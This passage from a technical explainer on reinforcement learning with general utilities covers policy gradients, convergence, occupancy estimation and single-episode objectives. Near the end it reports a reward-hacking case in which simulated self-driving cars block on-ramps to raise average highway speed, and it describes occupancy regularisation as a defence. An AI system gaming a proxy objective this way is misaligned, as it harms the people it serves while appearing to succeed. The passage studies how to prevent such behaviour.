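To use the theorem, the agent runs n episodes of K steps with its current policy, replaces z·d_θ and its gradient with sample averages, and solves the max-min problem for those averages. Zhang and colleagues do this with small alternating updates. The algorithm draws a state-action pair from the data, lowers z for that pair, and corrects every entry of z using the gradient of the conjugate. It then moves x a little towards the ordinary policy gradient for the current z. For the sum of squares, with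 the normalised occupancy, the update of z is

z ← z − α(e + z/2),

where α is the step size and e is 1 at the sampled pair and 0 elsewhere. On average this settles at z = −2d, which is ∇F(d).

The mean squared error of the estimated gradient falls as 1/n, so the typical error falls as 1/√n. Cutting each episode off at K steps adds a term of order γᴷ, which quickly becomes negligible as K grows.

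The bound holds under four conditions: the gradient of F is bounded, that gradient does not change too quickly, the conjugate does not change too quickly wherever it is finite, and the action probabilities change at a bounded rate with θ. The values Q are also assumed to be known, though unbiased and bounded estimates would do. Entropy's gradient violates the first two conditions, so entropy needs a smoothing constant here too. For a linear F, the extra terms vanish, leaving an error bound for ordinary reward.

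### Hidden convexity

Knowing the gradient doesn't guarantee that gradient ascent will find a good policy, because F(d_θ) need not be concave in θ. Gradient ascent on a nonconcave function can stop at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero but the function's value may be far below its maximum.

The running example loses its convexity once the policy uses the standard softmax form,

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)),

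where θ is the difference between the two actions' scores. Plotted against θ, f is a valley with its bottom at θ = 0, and on both sides it flattens out towards 0.82. That curve isn't convex. Yet its only stationary point is the optimum.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds much more widely. Suppose that θ∗ is stationary but some other achievable occupancy d′ is better than d∗, the occupancy at θ∗. Because F is concave, moving a fraction α of the way from d∗ towards d′ raises F by at least α(F(d′) − F(d∗)). If each occupancy corresponds to exactly one parameter vector, and nearby occupancies have nearby parameters, the parameters only have to move a distance proportional to α. F would then rise at a positive rate per unit of parameter movement, which is impossible at a stationary point, so no better d′ exists. This property is the problem's hidden convexity. The straight line from d∗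 to d′ becomes a curve in parameter space, but F still increases from the start of the curve.

The proof needs three conditions:

- The map from parameters to occupancies is one-to-one, and the sets of allowed parameters and achievable occupancies are both closed and convex.
- The derivatives of that map do not change too quickly.
- A small change in occupancy never requires a large change in parameters.

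A table of action probabilities, with one entry per state-action pair, meets all three conditions if every state has a positive chance of being the starting state. Suppose instead that an agent always starts in state A. It can stay there for a reward of 1 per step or move permanently to state B, where one action gives a reward of 2 per step and the other gives none. If its policy is to stay in A and to take the unrewarded action in B, moving to B would lower its reward. Because the agent never visits B, the gradient for its action there is zero. The policy is therefore a stationary point, even though it gets only half the reward it could. If some episodes began in B, the agent would learn the better action there, and moving to B would then increase its reward.

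Neural networks break the conditions. Many different weights can produce the same policy, so the map isn't one-to-one. This also happens with a softmax table, where adding the same number to every score in a state doesn't change the policy. A network of limited size also can't represent every policy, and the occupancies it can produce may not form a convex set.

*On the Convergence and Sample Efficiency of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient Method* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2021) weakens the first condition. It requires that the policy class can represent every policy and that, near each θ, part of the parameter space maps one-to-one onto the occupancies around d_θ, including a short step towards the optimum. A single constant must still bound how much the parameters change relative to the occupancy, across all θ. For a softmax policy, no such constant exists unless the scores are bounded.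 In the running example, the slope of p with respect to θ is p(1−p), so at p = 0.999 a small change in p requires a change in θ about a thousand times as large. The gradient of F with respect to θ is only −0.0016 there, even though the policy is close to one of the two worst.

Milosevic and Scherf accept that deep reinforcement learning always searches for a local optimum. They add that this is also true with ordinary reward, because the difficulty comes from the map between parameters and occupancies, not from the shape of F.

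### How fast it converges

Under these conditions, gradient ascent reaches the optimum at a known rate. Let hₖ be the gap between F at the optimum and F after k updates. Let L bound how quickly the gradient with respect to θ changes, ℓ bound how far the parameters move per unit change of occupancy, and D be the greatest distance between two achievable occupancies. With step size 1/L, one update does at least as well as moving a fraction α of the way towards the optimal occupancy, up to a penalty for the distance covered:

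hₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 − α)hₖ + α²Lℓ²D².

The best α turns this into

hₖ₊₁ ≤ hₖ − hₖ²/(4Lℓ²D²),

from which Zhang and colleagues obtain hₖ ≤ 4Lℓ²D²/(k + 1). The error falls as 1/k, whereas the usual analysis of non-convex problems gives a rate of 1/√k, and only towards a stationary point. Their result also covers ordinary reward as a special case. There it cuts the number of updates that a table-based policy needs for an error of ε from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε.

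If F is strongly concave, meaning curved by at least μ in every direction, the gap shrinks by a constant factor with each update:

hₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 1/(1 + Lℓ²/μ)) hₖ.

In the running example with p as the parameter, L = 3.24, ℓ² = 1/1.62 and μ = 2, so by the theorem each update at least halves the gap. In fact, a step of size 1/L lands exactly on p = 1/2, because f is quadratic in p. A curved objective can therefore need fewer updates than a linear one. State entropy doesn't generally meet the theorem's curvature condition, because two policies can take different actions and still have the same state visitation frequencies, and F is flat between them.

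The bound for a table-based policy also depends on the starting distribution. It grows with the square of the largest ratio between the share of time the optimal policy spends in a state and the probability of starting there. If the optimal policy spends a tenth of its time in a state where one episode in a thousand begins, the ratio is 100 and the bound grows by a factor of 10,000. All these rates are measured in updates with an exact gradient, not episodes of experience.

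### FrozenLake

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on FrozenLake, a simulated grid of 16 squares in which an agent with four possible moves has to reach a goal without falling into holes. The policy was a softmax table.

They first measured the accuracy of the estimated gradient by its cosine similarity to the true one, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. For each type of objective they tried, the similarity approached 1 as the sample grew. They then trained a policy to maximise state entropy. After 100,000 episodes it covered the grid much better than a policy that moves at random.

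The third experiment added squares with obstacles and used the logarithmic barrier to limit the cost of hitting them. The weight β of the barrier ranged from 0 to 4. The agent collected the most reward and hit obstacles most often at β = 0, and had the lowest cost and the lowest reward at β = 4.

The experiments confirm that the estimator works, but they have only 16 states, few enough to count visits directly, so they don't test the argument that led to the variational form. In the accuracy test, the researchers used such a count to compute the "true" gradient, estimating the two factors of the chain rule by brute force and multiplying them.

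### A reward that lasts for one step

Zahavy and colleagues object that the variational method has to solve a new saddle-point problem, the max-min over x and z, at every gradient step. Its convergence guarantee assumes an exact solution, but the algorithm finds only an approximate one, and they argue that this hurts its sample efficiency. Their own method instead solves a single saddle-point problem, framed as a two-player game.

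There is a simple way round the objection, because the saddle-point problem has an exact solution on paper. The sample averages are linear in z, just as the true quantities are. Repeating the two steps of the proof with estimates d̂ and Ĵ in place of d_θ and J gives

x = Ĵᵀ∇F(d̂).

This is the chain rule with estimates plugged in. The agent therefore still has to estimate its occupancy when it uses the conjugate, and the table for z is as large as a table for d would be.

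Later work uses the chain rule from the start. Set

r = ∇F(d_θ)

at the current policy, hold r fixed, and take one ordinary policy gradient step for it. Then estimate the occupancy of the new policy and compute a new r. Zhang and colleagues (2021) call r a quasi-reward, and others call it a pseudo-reward. The ordinary theorem applies after all, since a smooth F is almost linear over a short enough step.

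At p = 0.8 the pseudo-reward is −2d = −(0.2, 1.44, 0.36). The ordinary policy gradient theorem gives a gradient of 0.9 × (−1.44 + 0.36) = −0.972, which matches the variational result. Maximising this fixed pseudo-reward would take the agent to p = 0, but a gradient step of size 0.1 takes it only to about p = 0.703, where the pseudo-rewards of the last two states are closer together. At p = 1/2 they are equal, so the gradient is zero and the agent stays there.

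*Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) proves the result in the same form as the classic theorem. Let M(s′, a′ → s, a) be the expected discounted number of visits to (s, a) after the agent takes action a′ in s′. Then

∇_θd_θ(s, a) = Σₛ′,ₐ′ d(s′) M(s′, a′ → s, a) ∇_θπ(a′ | s′).

Multiplying M by r(s, a) and summing over all pairs (s, a) gives Q(s′, a′), the value of an action when the reward is r, and the ordinary policy gradient formula follows.

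For the logarithmic barrier, the pseudo-reward is r − βc/(C − c·d), where r is the original reward, c is the cost and C is the limit. The second term is a penalty on cost that grows as the agent approaches the limit. In the earlier example, with β = 0.05 and a limit of 0.6 on time in s1, the penalty reaches 0.05/(0.6 − 0.55) = 1 when the agent spends 0.55 of its time there. This cancels the reward of 1, so the agent stops increasing its time in s1.

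One easy mistake is to differentiate through the pseudo-reward as well. For the agent that imitates an expert with p = 0.75 by minimising the squared distance, the gradient then vanishes at p = 0.625 instead of 0.75, because r changes along with θ during differentiation.

The other is to reuse the same episodes carelessly. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* recommends estimating both the occupancy and Q from the same few trajectories, at no extra cost. Suppose each update in the running example uses a single episode. Whether it ends in s1 or s2, the reward −2d̂ computed from that episode gives it a total of −1.64. The standard estimator, REINFORCE, multiplies the total by the gradient of the log-probability of the choice, which is 1/p for s1 and −1/(1−p) for s2. The expected result is

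p × (−1.64/p) + (1−p) × 1.64/(1−p) = 0,

so the agent learns nothing on average, whatever p is. With n episodes per update, the expected estimate is 1 − 1/n times the true gradient, which is harmless for large n. Separate batches for the reward and the gradient remove this bias altogether.

### Getting by with fewer episodes

Each update changes the policy, so the agent needs new episodes to estimate the new gradient. Variance reduction reduces the number of episodes needed. The algorithm estimates the gradient accurately once, from a large batch, and then uses small batches to estimate only how the gradient changes from one policy to the next. When the policies are close, this change is small and its estimate has little noise.

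Both gradients have to come from the same episodes, although only one of the two policies generated them. Importance weights correct for this. Each weight is the product, over all steps in an episode, of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for the action taken. The weights can grow very large over a long episode. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 100 steps, the weight is almost 14,000. According to Zhang and colleagues (2021), earlier methods assumed that the weights' variance was bounded, which nobody could check.

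The paper's method, TSIVR-PG, limits the length of every update. For softmax policies and the paper's chosen limit, no weight can exceed e (about 2.7). The method applies the same correction to the occupancy estimate and computes the gradient with the pseudo-reward from the previous update so that the two estimates stay independent.

Ignoring logarithms and constants, TSIVR-PG needs 1/ε³ samples to find a policy whose gradient is at most about ε, even if F isn't concave. If F is concave and the local one-to-one condition holds, it needs only 1/ε² samples to come within ε of the best policy. Each cycle uses 1/ε² episodes for the large batch and about as many for the small batches combined. Reaching a gradient that small takes about 1/ε cycles. With hidden convexity, the error shrinks by a constant factor per cycle, so about log(1/ε) cycles are enough.

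In a 64-square version of FrozenLake with ordinary reward, the measured error fell in proportion to the number of episodes raised to the power −0.496, close to the theoretical −0.5. For a nonlinear objective that rewards even coverage, TSIVR-PG did better than the maximum-entropy method of Hazan and colleagues.

Barakat, Fatkhullin and He (2023) simplify the method in *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*. Their algorithm, N-VR-PG, uses one episode per update and no large batches. It normalises the gradient, so the step size alone sets the length of each update, which keeps the importance weights under control. Its sample requirements are the same as TSIVR-PG's.

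### Estimating occupancies in large environments

All this relies on an estimate of d. The usual one counts visits. After m episodes of H steps, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses

d̂(s, a) = ((1−γ)/m) × the sum of γʰ over all visits to (s, a), where h is the step of the visit,

and evaluates the gradient of its objective there. This needs one counter for every state-action pair. A single agent on a grid of ten by ten squares has 100 possible positions, but two agents have 10,000 joint positions, and most counters would stay at zero.

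Value functions have the same problem of size, and deep reinforcement learning handles it by training a network to satisfy the Bellman equation. *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) explains why that works less well for occupancies. A state's value depends on the states that come next, which the agent sees as it moves. Its occupancy depends on all the states that lead to it, and the agent can't sample the states it might have come from.

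*Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* runs into this difficulty. It argues that an occupancy should be no harder to estimate than Q, and proposes the update

d(sₜ) ← d(sₜ) + η[p₀(sₜ) + γd(sₜ₊₁) − d(sₜ)].

The rule updates each state's estimate from the next state's, so it computes a value function with p₀ as the reward, not an occupancy. In the running example, s1 always leads to itself and is never the starting state, so its estimate shrinks to zero for every p. The error affects the paper's proposed algorithm but not its gradient theorem.

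In 2023, Barakat and colleagues used regression to fit the occupancy as a weighted sum of chosen features. The later paper criticises this approach because the regression measures its error only at states drawn from the starting distribution. If a robot always starts in the same position, the error is not measured anywhere else.

The occupancy is a probability distribution, so the 2024 method, PG-OMA, fits a model of it by maximum likelihood. The agent collects states that follow the discounted distribution, for instance by stopping each episode with probability 1−γ at every step and recording the state where it stops. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters of a model, such as a neural network, to make those states as probable as possible. Multiplying the modelled state distribution by the policy gives d̂(s, a), which the algorithm needs only at the state-action pairs that occur in its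 episodes.

Estimating the occupancy to within ε takes about m/ε² samples, where m is the number of parameters in the model. The number of states doesn't appear in this formula. The result assumes that training finds the best fit, and an extra error remains if the model class doesn't contain the true occupancy.

| Method | Goal | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| TSIVR-PG, N-VR-PG | Gradient at most ε | 1/ε³ |
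| TSIVR-PG, N-VR-PG | Within ε of the best policy | 1/ε² |
| Regression on features (2023) | Gradient at most ε, plus a model error | 1/ε⁴ |
| PG-OMA | Gradient at most ε | m/ε⁴ |
| PG-OMA | Within ε of the best policy | m/ε⁴ |

The results showing that policy gradient reaches the best policy all assume a concave F and a locally one-to-one map, so they don't carry over to neural-network policies in general.

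Barakat and colleagues compared PG-OMA with counting on a grid world where several agents learn from demonstrations. Counting did fairly well with 100 states, but PG-OMA was clearly better with 1,000 and 10,000. PG-OMA also ran on a small StarCraft II battle, three units against four, where counting was not feasible. They describe these as proof-of-concept experiments and don't claim to beat specialised imitation methods.

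Exploration remains a separate difficulty. Lin and colleagues point out that most earlier theory assumes accurate values for every state-action pair, including pairs the agent rarely tries. Their algorithm rewards exploration, so it doesn't need the starting distribution to cover every state. They also extend it to linear MDPs, where the features of the next state are unknown. Estimating the transitions directly would require a vector for every possible next state. Their estimate sets the vector to zero for any state that has never appeared as a next state, so memory grows with the data collected, not the size of the environment.

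### The geometry of a step

A step of fixed length in θ can change behaviour a great deal or hardly at all. In the running example with a softmax policy, the gradient with respect to θ is

−1.62(2p−1) p(1−p),

and the factor p(1−p) makes learning very slow near p = 0 and p = 1. The natural policy gradient, which Lin and colleagues use, divides by a measure of how sensitive the policy is to θ, here 0.1p(1−p). The factor cancels and leaves −16.2(2p−1), which is largest where the policy is worst.

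Milosevic and Scherf make this idea general. Two of the most widely used deep learning methods, TRPO and PPO, choose each new policy to increase an estimated advantage while staying close to the old one. Milosevic and Scherf show that, to first order, the ideal form of this update is mirror descent on the occupancy polytope:

the next d maximises ∇F(dₖ)·(d − dₖ) − B(d, dₖ)/η,

where B measures how far the action probabilities have moved, weighted by how often the agent visits each state. Only ∇F(dₖ) depends on the objective. An engineer can therefore give such an algorithm the pseudo-reward in place of an ordinary reward and leave the rest unchanged, provided F is differentiable and the agent can estimate its occupancy.

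They also propose the Hessian policy gradient, which generalises the natural gradient by letting the designer choose how to measure distance between occupancies. In a test on a five-by-five grid, two policies had to differ from each other as much as possible while their mixture stayed close to a given policy. The Hessian version came close to the best solution and did better than a plain policy gradient with Lagrange multipliers. The diversity objective isn't concave, so hidden convexity offers no guarantee here. They leave several problems open, including convergence guarantees for parametrised policies and tests with deep networks.

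## What if behaviour is judged on only a few episodes?

The best policy in the running example goes to s1 half the time and to s2 half the time. Its visit frequencies, averaged over many episodes, score 0.415. But each episode settles in s1 or s2 for good, so the visit frequencies from a single episode score 0.82, as badly as the worst policies.

That average matters to someone who runs the same agent thousands of times. Mutti and colleagues point out that many applications don't allow this. A trading strategy is run on the real market once, and a robot trained on many simulated episodes may have to succeed in its first real one.

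### Averaging before or after

Let d̂ be the visit frequencies in K independent episodes under the same policy. They are random, and their expected value is the occupancy d. The infinite-trials objective averages the frequencies first and then applies f:

f(E[d̂]) = f(d).

The finite-trials objective applies f to the frequencies from K episodes and then averages the scores:

E[f(d̂)].

The earlier sections used the infinite-trials objective. For ordinary reward the choice makes no difference, because E[r·d̂] = r·E[d̂] = r·d for every K. For a convex f, Jensen's inequality gives

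f(E[d̂]) ≤ E[f(d̂)].

This inequality extends the definition of convexity from two points to any weighted average. If f is strictly convex, the two sides are equal only when d̂ is the same every time.

In the running example, let q be the fraction of the K episodes that go to s1. Its mean is p and its variance is p(1−p)/K, so E[q²] = p² + p(1−p)/K. The expected value of (1−q)² grows by the same amount, which gives

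E[f(d̂)] = 0.01 + 0.81(p² + (1−p)²) + 1.62p(1−p)/K.

At p = 1/2 this is 0.415 + 0.405/K.

| Episodes K | p = 0 or 1 | p = 1/4 | p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.668 | 0.618 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.547 | 0.456 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.519 | 0.419 |
| Infinitely many | 0.82 | 0.516 | 0.415 |

With one episode, every p scores 0.82, so mixing no longer helps. At K = 2, p = 1/2 is again the best choice.

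The finite-trials objective also depends on more than the occupancy. In the earlier example with a single state and two actions, left and right, an agent can be scored by the sum of squares of the two actions' shares. Three agents can all have an expected share of 1/2 for each action, and so the same f(d) of 0.5, but score differently over a single episode with γ = 0.9. An agent that tosses a coin once and repeats the chosen action scores 1, one that tosses a coin at every step scores 0.526 on average, and one that follows the fixed sequence described earlier, which splits the time evenly, scores 0.5.

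The number of episodes matters for the mixture policies that the game between policies and costs produces. Over one episode, a mixture's score is only the average of its members' separate scores, so converting the mixture into a stationary policy can change its score a lot.

A limit can also have a different effect when it applies to every episode instead of to the expected occupancy. Mutti and colleagues list linearly constrained problems among those where the number of episodes makes no difference, which is true if the limit applies to the expected occupancy. If every episode has to respect the earlier limit of 0.6 on time in s1, the only acceptable policy is p = 0 instead of p = 2/3. Santos and colleagues trace the study of such per-episode limits, known as sample-path constraints, to work by Ross and Varadarajan in the late 1980s.

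### How fast the gap closes

Santos and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap for any f that is strongly convex with constant c:

E[f(d̂)] − f(d) ≥ (c/2K) Σₛ,ₐ Var[d̂₁(s, a)],

where d̂₁ holds the frequencies from one episode. Strong convexity means that f(d̂) lies above the tangent plane at d by at least (c/2)‖d̂ − d‖². Averaging over d̂ removes the tangent plane's slope, because E[d̂] = d, and leaves c/2 times the sum of the variances. Averaging K independent episodes divides each variance by K.

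For the sum of squares, c is 2 and the bound is exact. In the running example, the shares of s1 and s2 each have variance 0.81p(1−p) in one episode, which gives the 1.62p(1−p)/K found above. The gap is largest for policies whose episodes differ most.

An engineer may care more about the loss from optimising the wrong objective. Let π∗ minimise f(d) and let π† minimise E[f(d̂)]. The loss is how much worse π∗ does than π† over K episodes. Mutti and colleagues show that if f changes by at most L times the total absolute change in the shares, the loss is at most of order LT√(S/K), where T is the episode length and S is the number of states. Their proof compares each policy's finite-trials score with its infinite-trials score, and uses the fact that observed frequencies concentrate around their mean as K grows.

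The factor T turns out to be unnecessary. By Jensen's inequality, π† scores at least its own f(d) over K episodes, and that is at least the f(d) of π∗. The loss is therefore no larger than the gap for π∗ alone, which is at most L times the expected distance between d̂ and d. Each state's share has a variance of at most d(s)/K, so this distance is at most

Σₛ √(d(s)/K) ≤ √(S/K),

and the loss is at most L√(S/K). Removing T makes a practical difference. Two sets of shares never differ by more than 2 in total, so no loss can exceed 2L. The shorter argument improves on that ceiling once K is more than a quarter of the number of states. With its constants included, Mutti and colleagues' bound needs more than 8T²S episodes to do so.

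These bounds fall as 1/√K, while the gap in the running example falls as 1/K. The gap falls as 1/K whenever f is smooth, but a kink in f can slow the rate to 1/√K. For the agent that maximises the smaller of two people's rewards, the expected shortfall at p = 1/2 is about 0.036 after 100 episodes, compared with a gap of 0.004 for the sum of squares.

### Do longer episodes help?

Santos and colleagues show that the gap fades only in some cases when episodes never end. Mutti and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that it would fade. One very long episode contains many visits, so its frequencies might average out. The running example is the counterexample from Santos and colleagues. Its episodes last forever, but each one stays in s1 or s2.

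| Setting | Linear f | Nonlinear convex f |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted | No gap | Gap in general |
| Average, unichain | No gap | No gap for stationary policies |
| Average, multichain | No gap | Gap in general |

With discounting, the gap remains because the early steps get most of the weight. With γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry 65% of the weight, so an endless episode counts for little more than a short one.

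Average occupancies have no such bias towards the start. In a unichain MDP, a stationary policy always ends up in the same region, and the long-run frequencies of a single episode converge to d with probability one. Judging the policy on one episode then gives the same result as judging it on many, provided f is continuous and bounded. In an MDP that isn't unichain, called multichain, different episodes can get stuck in different regions by chance. Santos and colleagues bound the gap from below using the probability of ending up in each region. For the running example with average occupancies, the bound is 2p(1−p)/K, which again equals the gap exactly.

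The restriction to stationary policies is important because, without it, an agent can toss a coin once and repeat the chosen action forever. In the MDP with a single state and two actions, each episode then contains only one of the two actions, even though the MDP is unichain.

Santos and colleagues checked the theory in three small environments. They added a small probability of jumping from any state to any other, which made all three unichain. The gap then disappeared in every environment with average occupancies but remained with discounting. However, this result concerns the limit of infinitely long episodes. If a jump happens once in a thousand steps, an episode has to last many thousands of steps before its frequencies settle.

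According to Santos and colleagues, Cyrus Derman noted in 1970 that minimising a function of observed average frequencies differs from minimising the same function of expected frequencies, but he gave no examples and did not measure the difference.

### Reacting to what has already happened

When behaviour is judged on a single episode, an agent can do better by tracking what it has done so far and correcting any imbalance. Mutti and colleagues compared two policies on three small problems over 1,000 runs. One was optimal for the infinite-trials objective, and the other was optimal for a single episode and could use the whole history.

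| Problem | Steps | Objective | Single-episode policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 6 | Entropy of visits to three states | Visited all three equally in every run |
| Imitation | 12 | KL divergence from an expert with shares of 1/3 and 2/3 | Matched the expert exactly in every run |
| Risk | 5 | CVaR with α = 0.4 | Clearly better on average |

In the exploration problem, the infinite-trials policy randomises in all three states, so some of its episodes visit the states unevenly. In the risk problem, the agent chooses between a safe state with a low reward and a risky one with a high reward, and it can also land by chance in a state with no reward. The history-dependent policy adjusts to how the episode has gone so far. The paper's objective for the risk problem is the CVaR of r·d, which is a single number once the episode is over. This makes sense as a measure of risk only if the CVaR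 is taken over the steps within an episode, where α = 0.4 selects the worst two of five steps.

Mutti and colleagues chose these problems to be as simple as possible, so the results show that the loss is real but not how large it usually is. They use the problems to challenge three assumptions in earlier work: that the infinite-trials objective can be used in place of the finite-trials one, that convex problems are only slightly harder than ordinary ones, and that stationary randomised policies are sufficient. The last two assumptions are correct for f(d), which the earlier work optimised, but not for E[f(d̂)].

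The journal version, *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2023), proves that for one episode there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and history-dependent. An agent without memory does worse when the best action in a state depends on how the agent got there, because its policy must treat every history the same way. Mutti and colleagues conclude that the best memoryless policy then has to randomise and sometimes chooses the wrong action.

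That conclusion is right for stationary policies but not for the paper's wider class of time-dependent policies, whose rule can change from step to step. An agent faces a given state at a given step at most once per episode. The expected score is therefore linear in the action probabilities for that state and step, so some deterministic choice is at least as good as any random one. Time-dependent policies don't benefit from randomising, though they can still score worse than history-dependent ones.

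Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, give an example that separates all three kinds of policy. A fair coin decides whether the agent starts in s1 or s2. Both lead to s0, where the agent chooses which of the two to visit next, and so on forever. The objective is d(s1)² + d(s2)², so the agent should divide its visits evenly. With γ = 0.9, the best achievable scores over one episode are:

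- 0.1530 for a stationary policy, which chooses each side with probability 1/2 and leaves the balance to chance.
- 0.1435 for a time-dependent policy, which can split the later visits evenly but can't adjust for where the episode started.
- 0.1385 for a history-dependent policy, which makes up for the start as well and divides the time exactly in half.

### Putting the history into the state

Mutti and colleagues show how to turn the single-episode problem into an ordinary one. In their extended MDP, each state is the complete history so far. The actions and their effects are unchanged. The reward is zero until the episode ends, and then it is −f(d̂), computed from the history that the final state contains. The expected total reward is therefore

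E[−f(d̂)] = −E[f(d̂)],

and maximising it is the same as minimising the single-episode objective. A fixed scalar reward is enough, and Bellman's equation holds again. The construction never uses convexity, so f can be any function of the visit frequencies. It is a case of the history-based reward that could not express an even split in the expected occupancy. It succeeds here because the goal itself is now an average over trajectories.

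Treating each history as a state is difficult because there are so many histories. With S states and A actions, there are (SA)ᵀ histories of length T. Ten states, four actions and ten steps already give about 10¹⁶.

Without discounting, most of this memory is unnecessary, because f depends on how often the agent visited each state and not on the order. The agent needs to track only its current state and how many times it has visited each state. In the exploration problem above, there are 729 possible sequences of six states but only 28 possible sets of visit counts. The number of sets can still be very large, at about four trillion for ten states and 100 steps.

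With discounting, the time of each visit matters. Santos and colleagues use an "occupancy MDP", whose state combines the original MDP's current state with a running occupancy. When the agent takes action a in state s at step t, the entry for (s, a) grows by γᵗ. At the end, the agent's loss is f applied to the normalised total. To keep the problem finite, they stop after H steps, which adds at most 8Lγᴴ to the gap between the resulting policy and the best one.

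A running occupancy is easier to store and update than a full history, but the occupancy MDP generally has as many states as there are histories. Santos and colleagues argue that each running occupancy corresponds to exactly one history, which is true for γ = 0.9 but not for every discount factor. At γ ≈ 0.618, where 1 = γ + γ², the sequences left-right-right and right-left-left give the same running occupancy. This does no harm, since an agent gains nothing by telling those histories apart.

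Mutti and colleagues (2023) distinguish three cases with several episodes, two of which reduce to the single-episode problem. If the episodes run one after another and the agent remembers the earlier ones, they amount to one long episode. If they run side by side and the copies of the agent can communicate, they amount to one episode with a much larger joint state. In the running example with K = 2, the agent can go to s1 once and to s2 once, and score exactly 0.415.

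Copies that run independently cannot coordinate in this way. In the running example, they do best when each tosses its own coin, which gives 0.618. Mutti and colleagues prove that this case does not, in general, reduce to a single-episode problem, because the optimal policy may have to be random. Giving each copy a separate history-based reward doesn't help because, as before, it can't make p = 1/2 the only optimum.

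### What the memory costs

Santos and colleagues prove that no method can search the larger state space efficiently in every case unless P = NP. Their proof uses the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some subset of a list of whole numbers adds up to a given target. They build a chain with one state per number, and in each state the agent chooses whether to include that number. The objective is the squared difference between the total and the target, which is convex in the visit frequencies. A policy with a score of zero exists exactly when a suitable subset exists.

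The numbers 3 and 5 with a target of 4 show why the infinite-trials version is so much easier. An agent that includes each number with probability 1/2 has an expected total of 4, so its infinite-trials score is zero. But the total in any single episode is 0, 3, 5 or 8, so the best possible score for one episode is 1.

Mutti and colleagues (2023) already stated that the single-episode problem is NP-hard, but the first step of their proof sketch shows how to solve it with a method for partially observable problems, which are hard. A proof of hardness needs a reduction in the opposite direction, so the subset sum argument is a safer basis for the claim.

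Problems that are hard in the worst case can still have good solutions in practice. Santos and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which plans only from the agent's current situation. At each step, the algorithm simulates many possible continuations, concentrates on the promising ones, and picks an action. It converges to the best action as the number of simulations grows. They ran 4,000 search iterations per step, with γ = 0.9 and 10 runs per setting, and compared the result with a random policy and with the best policy for the infinite-trials objective.

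| Task and environment | Random | Best for infinite trials | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, three-state example | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Entropy, FrozenLake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Entropy, Taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Entropy, Mountain Car | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitation, two-state example | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Imitation, FrozenLake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Imitation, Taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
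| Imitation, Mountain Car | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Worst of three costs, small example | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.07 |

Lower scores are better, and tree search scored best in every task except Taxi imitation, where it tied. In the larger exploration tasks, the infinite-trials policy was only slightly better than acting at random. The comparison favours tree search in one respect, because it relies on a simulator and a lot of computation during the episode, while the infinite-trials policy is fixed in advance. The running occupancy also has an entry for every state-action pair, which Santos and colleagues acknowledge may be impractical in large environments.

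Learning from experience is less of an obstacle than planning. Mutti and colleagues (2023) show that if an oracle can solve the planning problem and the agent knows f, total regret over N episodes is of order T²S√(AN). This is larger than the √(TSAN) for ordinary reward, but it still grows only as the square root of N.

Planning takes much less computation if the objective depends on only a few facts about the past. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, where the agent earns several rewards at once, has such objectives. If W combines the total rewards R into one score, researchers in this field call the average score, E[W(R)], the "expected scalarised return" and the score of the average rewards, W(E[R]), the "scalarised expected return".

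In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) give the example of a robot taxi that serves two neighbourhoods and has time for three moves. It can complete three rides in the first, two in the second, or one in each. Let W be the square root of the product of the two ride totals, which rewards balance. If the taxi tosses a fair coin to decide which single neighbourhood to serve, its expected totals are 1.5 and 1, so its scalarised expected return (W of the expected totals) is 1.22. But in each episode one of the neighbourhoods gets no rides, so the expected scalarised return (the expected value of W) is zero. Completing one ride in each neighbourhood scores 1 by both measures.

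To maximise the expected scalarised return, Peng and colleagues add the rewards collected so far and the time left to the state. With t steps left out of T, Bellman's equation becomes

V(s, R, t) = the largest value, over actions a, of Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, R + γᵀ⁻ᵗ r(s, a), t−1),

where r(s, a) is now a list of rewards and V(s, R, 0) = W(R). Their algorithm rounds the accumulated rewards to a grid, so that many histories share one state. For a smooth W and a fixed number of rewards, this avoids the exponential dependence on the number of environment states and still comes close to the best policy.

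The subset sum problem is of this kind, because the agent only has to remember one running total. The standard method for solving it is fast when the numbers are small. State entropy, by contrast, depends on a separate total for every state, so the grid has one dimension per state, and rounding alone doesn't prevent the number of grid points from growing exponentially.

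## Where are such objectives used in training AI systems?

The most direct use is to keep an agent close to behaviour that people already trust. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train agents on a proxy reward that approximates it. An agent may score well on the proxy but badly on the real goal, a failure called reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes simulated self-driving cars whose proxy reward was the average speed of traffic. The cars learned to block a highway's on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

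Average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic when people drive normally, because human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp permanently. It becomes unreliable in states that normal driving doesn't reach. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise an agent for moving its occupancy away from that of a trusted policy. They had already tried this idea on a gridworld and a driving task in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (2023).

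### A penalty with a guarantee

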